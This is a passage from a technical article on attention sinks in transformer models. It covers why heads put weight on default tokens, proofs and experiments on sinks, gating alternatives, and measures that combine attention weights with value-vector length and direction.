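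### A proof that some tasks require a sink

All of this is evidence that models use sinks to switch heads off, but they could have learned another way to do it. For example, a head could spread its weight over ordinary tokens and have a value matrix that maps them all to zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this fails for a simple task in which a head must sometimes act and sometimes do nothing.

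Each input is a sequence of vectors that starts with a marker and contains one trigger, at a random position $j$. Three coordinates of each vector show whether it is the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the remaining coordinates contain random content (zero for the marker). At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the vectors after the marker, up to and including the trigger itself:

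$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1} \sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}$$

At every other position, the model must output the zero vector. The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible sequence, so a model with a low average error can still have a high loss.

The main theorem is about models with a single softmax attention layer. For any tolerances $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, there is a loss level $\eta > 0$ such that every model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs,

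$$\alpha_{i,1} \geq 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

As the model gets closer to solving the task, the attention weight on the marker must approach 1 at every position where the model has nothing to output.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that models with arbitrarily small errors could leave a fixed amount of weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position. The output there has to be almost zero. Ran-Milo uses short sequences to show that the tokens' contributions cannot just cancel out, so each must be almost zero. Since the weight is not small, the value matrix must map those tokens to almost zero.

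The head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the correct output depends on the content that the matrix erased. If two erased tokens, $z$ and $z'$, differ in one content coordinate and each is placed between a marker and the same trigger, the correct outputs differ by $(z-z')/2$. The model's outputs, however, can differ noticeably only along one fixed direction, that of the trigger's own value vector. For at least one content coordinate, a change along that direction cannot produce the required difference, so the error cannot be small.

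Ran-Milo contrasts this with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and uses the positive ones as weights without making them sum to one. A one-layer ReLU model can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the marker at non-trigger positions, because its weights can all be zero. In experiments on 16-token sequences, softmax models put nearly all their weight on the marker at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none there.

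The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. Ran-Milo trained a softmax model with four layers of four heads that solved the task, and one of its heads put almost no weight on the marker. The theorems also cover only single-head attention layers, without the feed-forward networks and residual stream of a real transformer, although the experiments with several layers did include residual connections.

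The theorem is also about a specific task, not language in general. The apostrophe head suggests that real models contain heads that do similar tasks, but the theorem cannot show how many. It also cannot show whether Llama 3.1 8B, which puts 71% of its attention on the first token, needs to put that much there.

### Limiting the mixing of information

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as a way to limit how much a network mixes information between positions. Each attention layer does some of this mixing, and too much of it over many layers makes the vectors at different positions too similar to be useful. The problem gets worse in deeper models and longer texts. Weight on the first token reduces the mixing because that token contains nothing from the rest of the text.

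They support this with a bound on how much the final vector at position $j$ can depend on the initial vector at position $i$. Write $x_i^{(0)}$ for the initial vector and $x_j^{(L)}$ for the vector after $L$ layers. Then

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \leq C^L \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \cdots \to k_{L-1} \to j} a^{(1)}_{k_1 i}\, a^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1} \cdots a^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}}$$

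where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model and $a^{(l)}_{km}$ is the attention from position $k$ to position $m$ in layer $l$, summed over heads, with an extra term for the residual stream when $k = m$. The sum runs over every route by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$. No route from a later token passes through the first position, since that position can attend only to itself. Extra weight on the first token therefore comes out of the weights along these routes and lowers the bound.

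This is an upper limit, and reducing it does not guarantee that the actual influence falls. To measure the influence directly, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a passage about Shakespeare and changed one word from "greatest" to "best". They compared the vectors at every position and layer before and after the change, once with the start-of-text marker and once without it. The change affected the other positions much more when the marker was missing.

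The test used one passage and one word, and removing the marker may have damaged the model as well as increasing the mixing. Among Barbero and colleagues' small models, those trained with the marker always in first place made far worse predictions without it. One trained without this restriction did almost as well (its loss went from 2.67 to 2.68) and used the first ordinary token as a sink instead. Gemma seems more like the models that needed the marker, because its attention maps became much more diffuse without it. If so, damage to the model could account for some of the spread.

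Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, with context lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent in the model with the shortest context and became much more common as the context grew, though the models' losses were similar. The mixing account predicts both this pattern and the stronger sinks in larger Llama 3.1 models. The no-op account is compatible with these results but gives no obvious reason to expect them.

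The no-op and mixing accounts mostly describe the same behaviour at different scales. A head that adds nothing at a position also mixes nothing into it, and Barbero and colleagues themselves describe sinks as a way to build approximate no-ops. The accounts differ when the sink has a large value vector, because the head then adds a substantial vector to the residual stream and is not performing a no-op. In a causal model with a fixed marker, however, that vector is the same for every text, so the weight on the marker still limits how much the other tokens affect one another. Evidence that a sink's value vector matters would therefore count against the no-op account for that head, but not against the mixing account.

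### Giving heads another way to switch off

If heads attend to default tokens because softmax gives them no other way to do nothing, providing another way should reduce that attention. Researchers have tried changing the normalisation, adding an explicit gate and adding an artificial sink.

Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function of each score, so that each weight lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. In models with 60 million parameters, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 18.18% to 0.44%. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled the weights to sum to one, the share was 30.24%. The sinks in these models therefore depend on the weights summing to one rather than on the exponential function in softmax. At one billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the share from 45.11% to 2.46%, with a slightly worse loss (3.10 against 3.07). Because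 the unnormalised weights do not sum to one, Gu and colleagues rescaled them afterwards to measure the sinks.

The learned gate in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* keeps softmax and makes explicit the scaling that $1-\alpha_0$ provides implicitly. The model computes the gate from the vector at the query's position. The study compared several types of gate in models with 15 billion parameters, and the differences between their results are more informative than the overall success of gating.

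| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| On the output, separate for each dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| On the output, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| On the output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

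The gate that cannot go below 0.5 leaves first-token attention almost unchanged. It is just as flexible mathematically as an ordinary gate, but it cannot switch a head off. This makes it unlikely that the other gates remove the sink merely by making the model more expressive. The shared gate cannot close one head while leaving another open, and a gate on the value vectors cannot close a head for one query while leaving it open for the next. Both remove only part of the sink. (The text of the study says that these two gates do not reduce attention to the first token, but its own figures show a drop of about a third.)

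An artificial sink is a more direct substitute for the default token. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then had a sink on the extra key, and none had one on the first token. They next made the fixed value vector longer, so that attending to the extra key would add something to the head's output. In one series, the share of heads with a sink on the extra key fell from 70% at length 1 to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, where 26% of heads again had a sink on the first token. The models' losses were practically the same throughout. This is some of the best evidence for the no-op account, because fewer heads had a sink on the extra key as attending to it added more to their output.

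OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a simpler version, in which each head includes one learned number, called a learned sink, in the softmax alongside the tokens' scores. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in a ten-billion-parameter model at the Chinese AI company MiniMax. In some heads the learned sink received most of the weight that had gone to the first token, but in others the first token remained the dominant sink. The learned sinks did not consistently improve the model's predictions, so they were left out of the final design. Fu and colleagues report that in DeepSeek-V4, which also has learned sinks, the first token can still receive substantial attention.

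It is unclear why this worked less well than Gu and colleagues' extra key. A single learned number may give the head less control because it is the same for every query, whereas a key's score depends on the query. But the near-identical scores that Guo and colleagues found suggest that a constant should often be enough. The large difference in size between the models may also matter. Or the first token may supply a vector that some heads need, which a sink with a value of zero could not replace. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations.

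First-token sinks remain common in current models. In the final MiniMax design, a small learned component selects only 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query to attend to. Lai and colleagues did not force this component to select the first block, but it learned to do so across all layers and heads. Gates have also become more common, and Fu and colleagues list Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among the models that use them.

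Attention maps from a model without sinks look more sensible, but they are not necessarily easier to interpret. In the example with "Birds" and "sing", suppose the marker's value vector is exactly zero. A standard head gives "Birds" 11% of its weight. A gated head could produce the same output without the marker by giving "Birds" 73% and multiplying the result by 0.156. The gated head's map seems to show heavy reliance on "Birds", although the word contributes exactly as much as in the standard head. The weight on the marker in the standard head's map shows that the head is mostly off, but the gated head's map lacks this information because it does not include the gate.

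## What an attended token contributes: the weight and the value vector

As the example with "Birds" and "sing" showed, a large attention weight on a very short value vector adds little to a head's output. Researchers have several measures that combine the weight with the length or direction of the value vector, and these can give very different results for the same default token.

Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its weight to a default token, 0.15 to a noun and 0.05 to a verb, and their value vectors are (−0.2, 0.1), (3, 0) and (0, 1). After weighting, the three tokens add (−0.16, 0.08), (0.45, 0) and (0, 0.05), so the head's output is (0.29, 0.13), most of which comes from the noun.

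### The length of what a token adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that each token adds. A value vector passes through the head's output matrix before it reaches the residual stream, so they combine the two steps into one function:

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that the attention layer receives at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ over all tokens $j$. The measure of token $j$'s contribution is the norm (length) of its term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

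If the vectors in the example have already passed through the output matrix, the three terms have lengths of 0.179, 0.45 and 0.05. The default token accounts for 26% of the sum of these lengths, but 80% of the attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' study. The weights had the familiar peaks on [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas, but the norms for these tokens were generally small. Heads that attended more to one of these tokens tended to receive a shorter vector from it, which offset the larger weight. The rank correlation between the weight and $\|f(x)\|$ was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

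These short vectors help explain the tiny gradients that Clark and colleagues found for attention to [SEP]. They also support the no-op explanation for BERT.

BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, and it was still 0.69 when special tokens, periods and commas were excluded. For attention weights, the correlations with rarity were 0.06 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mostly through vector length, which an attention map doesn't show. Much of this reduction comes from the learned function $f$, since the vectors entering the attention layer vary much less in length than those that $f$ produces.

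Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match words between the two languages. Compared with human alignments, the best layer had an error rate of 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. The end-of-sentence token often had a large weight but a short vector, so it caused fewer errors with norms. Agreement with human alignments is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. The better argument for norms is that they measure the vectors the head adds.

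Short value vectors are also common at the first token of newer models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that in each of five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the first token's value vector had a median length between 5% and 30% of what was typical for the same head. In vision-language models, which process images as well as text, sinks within the image can have the same property. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that such sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image in several models, but the vectors they added were only 3% to 16% as long as the full output.

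A token with a short value vector can still make the largest single contribution if its weight is high enough. A vector of length 0.1 with a weight of 0.8 adds more than a vector of length 1 with a weight of 0.05. For each head, Mudarisov and colleagues identified the token that most often added the longest weighted vector. It was the first token in about 51% of heads in Gemma 7B and 60% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the other three models, it was neither the first token nor the current one in at least half of the heads. A sink's value vector can also be long, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions.

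If vector lengths matter, they should also help identify heads that a model can do without. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They scored every head on each input in 12 ways, set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU. When they selected heads by their average weight on the first token, they could remove 4.61% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other scores for each model, they could remove 12.18%.

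Comparing first-token weight with the best of eleven alternatives for each model gives the alternatives some advantage. But one score, the average length of the head's output relative to other heads in its layer, ranked among the top three in 13 of the 14 models. The difference was largest in the OLMo models. In OLMo 2 7B, first-token weight identified only 0.42% of heads as removable, compared with 8.34% for output length. In three models, first-token weight did slightly better than every alternative. A head that attends mostly to the first token is therefore often inactive, but its output is usually a better indicator of inactivity than its attention map.

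### Adding direction

Lengths alone cannot show whether vectors reinforce or cancel each other. In the example, the default token's vector points partly in the opposite direction to the noun's. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone take this into account by measuring how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the output. Writing $\tilde{v}_j$ for the value vector after the output matrix, the contribution of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ is

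$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product. The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The weighted vectors add up to the output, so the contributions sum to one. A negative contribution means the token's vector has a component in the direction opposite to the output.

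For the default token in the example, the factors are 0.80, 0.70 and −0.63, and their product is −0.36.

| Token | Attention weight | Share of summed lengths | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default token | 80% | 26% | −36% |
| Noun | 15% | 66% | 129% |
| Verb | 5% | 7% | 6% |

The default token makes the output shorter, although the norm measure could be read as showing that it supplies a quarter of the output. Setting that token's vector to zero, with the weights unchanged, would increase the output's length from 0.32 to 0.45.

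These percentages are relative to each head's output, so they can be very large in a head that adds almost nothing. To compare heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also calculate contributions to the combined output of all heads in a layer. By this measure, the first token in Llama 3.1 8B contributes 14% on average, although it receives 71% of the attention. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, it contributes 24% and receives 63%. Both average contributions include negative values, which can hide large effects. For example, a token that contributes 50% for one query and −22% for another averages 14% but matters a lot for both.

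The opposing direction in the example is typical of real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 for the first token in all five of their models.

This opposition complicates the idea of an implicit gate. If the default token's vector were zero, the output would be shortest when that token had all the weight. In the example, with the noun and verb kept in the same proportion, the output is shortest when the default token has about 92% of the weight. It is then half as long as the default token's own vector, which would be the entire output at 100%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a similar minimum below full weight in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens,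 and report that the model's predictions get worse when they shrink the first token's value vector.

### Which factor matters most

Cunningham and Muça Cirone used regressions to measure how well each factor predicts the contributions in Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled five million contributions from educational web pages and fitted a separate regression for each combination of factors. The table gives the share of variance in contributions that each combination explained.

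| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight and relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The attention weight explains almost half of the variance in later tokens' contributions, but only 8% for the first token. Attention maps are therefore least informative about contributions at the position where they usually show the most attention. Multiplying the weight by the value vector's length, as the norm measure does, raises the figure for the first token only to 16%. One reason is that weights and lengths are never negative, so they cannot be used to predict whether a token adds to the output or opposes it.

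All three factors together would fully explain the contribution, because it is defined as their product. The regressions therefore describe how contributions vary within one model but cannot show what would happen if someone changed a weight. The results on mathematics problems were very similar, with 0.085 for the first token's weight and 0.455 for later tokens.

### Deletion tests and the missing sinks

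A contribution to a layer's output need not matter for the prediction, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested their measure by removing tokens from mathematics problems and educational web pages in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. For each head, they scored every token by its average contribution to later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity. If a measure is faithful, removing the tokens it ranks highest should raise perplexity a lot, and removing those it ranks lowest should raise it little.

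The experiments compared raw weights, weights multiplied by vector length, the same product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. Contribution weights did best in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate, and raw weights generally did worst. Adding direction to the measure brought the largest improvement. On several question-answering and language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B also kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined what to remove.

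However, the main tests never remove sink tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone exempted any token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with that of the start-of-text marker, because they wanted to measure the importance of meaningful content and removing sinks does disproportionate damage. The exemption is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves out the tokens for which weights and contributions disagree most. The tests therefore show that contribution weights are better at ranking ordinary tokens, but not that a model can do without a sink whose contribution is small.

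The results were quite different when they allowed the removal of sinks. Removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline. The test treats a ranking as more faithful if removing its top tokens does more damage, so by that standard raw attention did better. Cunningham and Muça Cirone interpret the collapse as a failure of attention weights, because they rank structural tokens as important when they aren't. This makes sense if importance means semantic content, but if it means reliance, the collapse is evidence that the models relied on the sinks.

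Qwen3 8B had the opposite problem. It has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked them low, so the test for unimportant tokens removed them early and the model's predictions soon got worse. In both cases the procedure removed only value vectors and left the attention weights in place. The damage therefore cannot come directly from weight moving to other tokens in the same head, although changes in one layer can alter the weights in later layers.

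### Effective attention

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the form of an attention map but removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Write $A$ for the matrix of attention weights, with one row per query, and $T$ for the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$. The head's output is then $AT$. If a row vector $u$ satisfies $uT = 0$, adding it to a row of $A$ changes the weights but not the output. All such vectors form the left null space of $T$.

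This null space is large in long texts. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so at most 64 rows of $T$ can be linearly independent, and a text of $n$ tokens has a null space of at least $n - 64$ dimensions. Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a part $A^{\parallel}$ that lies in the null space and a part $A^{\perp}$ at right angles to it:

$$AT = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})\,T = A^{\perp}T$$

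They call $A^{\perp}$ effective attention. On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the large peak in attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared from the effective weights, and so did the sharp peak for punctuation in the last layers.

They also proved that a head's output does not determine its weights in texts of more than 65 tokens, even if the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a narrower definition, which counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could produce it from its queries and keys. Alternative weights are a weaker objection to attention maps if the head could never produce them.

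In the worked example, the effective attention weights are about 0.006 for the default token, 0.097 for the noun and 0.129 for the verb, and they produce exactly the same output, (0.29, 0.13). The default token's weight is now almost zero, even though its vector took 0.16 off the first entry. The verb now has more weight than the noun, although the noun still supplies nearly all of the first entry, the larger of the two.

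Effective attention consists of the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that reproduce the output. Here the noun's weight falls from 0.15 to 0.097 because the default token no longer offsets part of the noun's contribution. The new weights produce the same output but sum to only 0.23. If the weights must sum to one, only the original 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 reproduce the output in this example. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) makes the related criticism that effective weights are hard to interpret because they can be negative and need not sum to one.

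The method also depends on text length. If a text has no more than 64 tokens and their vectors are linearly independent, the null space contains only zero, so BERT's effective weights equal its raw weights. A default token with a tiny value vector then keeps its full weight. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the norm measure does not have this problem, because it multiplies each token's weight by the length of its vector.

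*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) tested effective attention more broadly. Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and classified its attention maps with Kovaleva and colleagues' method. With effective attention in place of standard attention, vertical patterns, in which many queries attend to the same few tokens, fell from 31.8% of maps to 13.0% in a paraphrase task and from 27.9% to 5.1% in a question-answering task. In a sentiment task, they fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%.

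They then measured attention from [CLS] in the final layer. With raw weights, [SEP] was among the two most attended token types in four of the five tasks. With effective attention, it stayed among the top two in only one of those four, the sentiment task, and punctuation also received less attention. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed, whether the query was [CLS] or another word.

The result for [CLS] conflicts with the one example that Brunner and colleagues examined closely, in which the weights on both [CLS] and [SEP] vanished. It also differs from Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that [CLS] contributes little. Sun and Marasović used fine-tuned models, whose classifiers read the final vector at [CLS], while the other two studies used BERT before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have made attention to [CLS] more useful, but no direct comparison has settled this.

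The size of the changes is also puzzling. Inputs in the paraphrase task's development set average 58 tokens, so effective attention should equal raw attention for many of them. Sun and Marasović set the maximum input length to 128 tokens, and their calculation may have included the empty positions that pad shorter texts to that length. This could explain the size of the changes, because those positions would enlarge the null space and let effective weights spread onto tokens outside the text.

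### From a layer's output to the prediction

These measures describe what a token adds to the output of a head or an attention layer, and that output is only one part of the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated how much of the result at each position in BERT comes from other positions. Their estimate was 97.1% using attention weights and 85.2% using norms. It fell to 22.3% when they included the vector already in the residual stream, and to 18.8% when they also included layer normalisation, which rescales the result. A token can therefore contribute most of the output of attention and still change the vector at a position only slightly.

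The direction that matters for the prediction may also differ from the direction of the head's output. Suppose the rest of the model uses only the second entry of the output (0.29, 0.13). The default token supplies 0.08 of that 0.13, the verb 0.05, and the noun nothing. The default token then provides 62% of what affects the prediction, although its signed contribution to the head's output is −36%. To account for this, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, measure how much each token's vector raises or lowers the score of a particular next word. *DecompX* (2023) describes a method that follows each token's share through every layer to a classifier's scores.

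The measures also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they do not capture how a model can rely on a token to take weight away from other tokens.

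## Whether default tokens carry information

A default token can add a long vector to a head's output and still carry no information about the text, because that vector may be the same for every text. Attention to a token is informative only if either the token's vector or the weight that heads give it varies with the text.

A model may also hold information that it never uses. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those vectors. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by replacing a vector with one from a different text and checking whether the output changes to match.

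### The argument from causal attention

The strongest case that a default token carries no information is a causal model that always starts with the same marker. Since the first position can attend only to itself, each layer computes the new vector there from the old one alone. If $x_1^{(l)}$ is the first position's vector after $l$ layers and $F_l$ stands for everything the next layer computes there, then

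$$x_1^{(l+1)} = F_l\big(x_1^{(l)}\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_1^{(L)} = F_{L-1}\big(\cdots F_1\big(F_0(x_1^{(0)})\big)\cdots\big)$$

No other token appears in this formula. The marker's initial vector is the same for every prompt, so its vector at each layer and its key and value in each head are also the same across prompts. A probe that read only these vectors would give the same answer for every prompt.

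Lee (2025) makes this argument in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* and concludes that attention never updates the first token. That is slightly too strong, since attention can still add a vector computed from the first token itself, but it can't add information from the rest of the text.

The argument also applies when a chatbot's developers put the same instructions before every conversation. All the tokens in those instructions, including the commas and full stops, have constant vectors. A constant vector can still be useful, because training can store anything in it that helps with text in general. Some researchers have argued that the first token encodes global information. If that token is a fixed marker, the information can only be about the training data or the task, not the prompt.

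The argument does not hold if the first token varies, as it does in GPT-2, because the vector at the first position can then encode which token is there. It still cannot encode anything about the words that follow.

In a bidirectional model, a default token can also gather information from the rest of the input, although Clark and colleagues' observation that BERT's [SEP] mostly attends to [SEP] suggests that this token gathers little. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Its start marker stays almost constant even though it can attend to both. In 12 of 18 layers, the part of the model that plans actions attends more to this marker than to either the images or the instruction. Replacing the marker's value vectors with those from a different scene hardly changed the planned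 actions (a median deviation of 0.003 on a normalised scale), whereas setting the vectors to zero changed them by 0.238. The actions therefore depended on the marker's vectors, but hardly on which scene they came from.

Position also matters, because even in a causal model a separator or full stop can attend to the content before it. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues identify a class of sinks that differ fundamentally from the start marker, whereas earlier studies had found only sinks that resembled it. Findings about the start marker therefore need separate confirmation for other sinks.

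### Information in the attention weight

A token with a constant value vector can still help pass on information. Suppose a head gives the token a weight of 0.10 when a text has some feature and 0.95 when it doesn't, and the token's value vector is always (0, 2). The token then adds (0, 0.2) in the first case and (0, 1.9) in the second, and a later layer can use the second entry to tell the cases apart. If half of all texts have the feature, the weighted vector carries one bit of information about it, even though the value vector carries none.

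This can work even if the marker's value vector is zero. The head then adds 90% of its average of the other tokens' value vectors when the feature is present and 5% when it is absent, and later layers can detect the difference as long as that average is not close to zero. In both versions, the information comes from the query and the other tokens' keys, while the marker only provides a fixed score to compare theirs against.

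Swapping value vectors between prompts cannot detect information carried by the attention weight on a token. In a causal model, a fixed marker at the start of every prompt always has the same value vector, so the swap would change nothing even if the weight on the marker were highly informative.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* presents SinkProbe, a method that detects hallucinations (incorrect or unsupported statements) with a classifier that receives only scores computed from attention to sinks. The paper proposes that heavy attention to sinks marks a shift from using the input to relying on what the model learned in training. The detection results show that the weights contain information about whether an answer is reliable, but not that the language model uses that information. However, the classifier relied most on sinks with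 long value vectors. Changes in the weight on those sinks have the largest effect on the residual stream, so later layers could at least detect them.

### Telling a no-op from a broadcast

Fesser and colleagues compare the no-op explanation with a broadcast hypothesis, in which many positions attend to one token and each receives the same substantial vector from it. Both produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map, so the researchers developed two diagnostics that use more than the attention weights.

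One is the length of the sink's value vector. Suppose every query in some group gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the head's output for those queries has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \leq \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The other tokens share a weight of at most $\epsilon$, so they can add at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ to the output. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 2$, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.21. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit rises to 2.2, which is above $V_{\max}$ and so adds no constraint. A no-op therefore requires a short value vector only when the sink has nearly all the weight. At moderate weights, the other tokens can cancel a longer one.

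The other diagnostic is the rank of the update. If one sink dominates, every position receives a multiple of the same vector. Put the vectors that the head adds into a matrix $U$ with one row per position. Its stable rank is

$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}$$

which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are multiples of one vector, and higher if they point in several directions. A no-op sink can also produce a low rank, so a sink counts as a broadcast only if its value vector is also of ordinary length.

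Value length and stable rank don't measure whether a sink carries information about the input. A sink that supplies the same long vector for every input has an ordinary value length and a stable rank of 1, so neither measure distinguishes it from a sink that supplies a summary of the input.

### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on tasks that require each behaviour. In the no-op task, the input is a sequence of 32 vectors. The first is a dedicated token that is the same for every input, and the rest are random. A model with one attention head has to leave some of the random vectors unchanged and turn the others into zero. Attention must therefore add nothing to the first group and cancel the second.

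After training, queries that needed no update gave the first token 99.29% of their weight on average, while the others gave it 1.22%. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. Although the first token's vector never varies, the weight on it clearly carries information about which kind of query is attending.

In the broadcast task, a model with two layers has to add a rotated copy of one vector, the source, to every position:

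$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}$$

Here $R$ is a fixed rotation and $j^*$ is the position whose vector extends furthest in a fixed direction. The source can be at any position, so the sink's position has to change with the input. In the model that Fesser and colleagues examined most closely, the source received 93% of the attention in layer 1 and 97% in layer 2.

They then changed the sink's value vector, or blocked attention to the sink, and measured the model's mean squared error on the original task.

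| Change at the sink | No-op task | Broadcast, layer 1 | Broadcast, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value vector set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Sink's value vector from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary value vector from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the sink blocked | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the no-op task, the model relied on the sink as a place to put attention weight. The sink's own vector made no difference, but blocking attention to the sink forced the weight onto ordinary tokens and raised the error. Replacing the sink's vector with an ordinary one raised the error even more, so the high attention weight would have passed on a large vector if the sink had had one.

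Layer 2 of the broadcast model relied on information in the sink's vector. When Fesser and colleagues inserted the sink's vector from another input, the output moved towards what the task would require if the source came from that input. The error against this new target fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Inserting an ordinary vector from the same input changed the output by about as much, but the error against the new target was 2.123.

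Layer 1 shows that a high attention weight can be misleading even when a deletion test supports it. The source received nearly all the attention in that layer, and zeroing its vector did more damage than in layer 2. But a sink vector from a different input worked almost as well as the original and barely moved the output towards the new target (1.914 to 1.868). The model needed a vector of roughly the right kind in layer 1, but the content that reached the output came through layer 2.

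### Sinks in image models

Fesser and colleagues applied the diagnostics to DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer that treats each small patch of an image as a token and adds a [CLS] token. The main sink was [CLS] in the early layers and one or more patches in the later ones. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, which indicates a no-op. In deeper layers, a separate cluster of sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about 1, which indicates a broadcast.

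As mentioned earlier, a sink vector from another image could largely replace the original in these broadcast sinks. The head's average sink vector worked similarly well, so the broadcasts carried little information about the image in the heads tested. These sinks resemble layer 1 of the broadcast model more than layer 2.

Developers sometimes give vision transformers extra learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers received nearly all the attention that had gone to [CLS] and patch sinks. Most of the register sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group had the signature of a broadcast. Adding registers therefore moved both kinds of sink to the new tokens.

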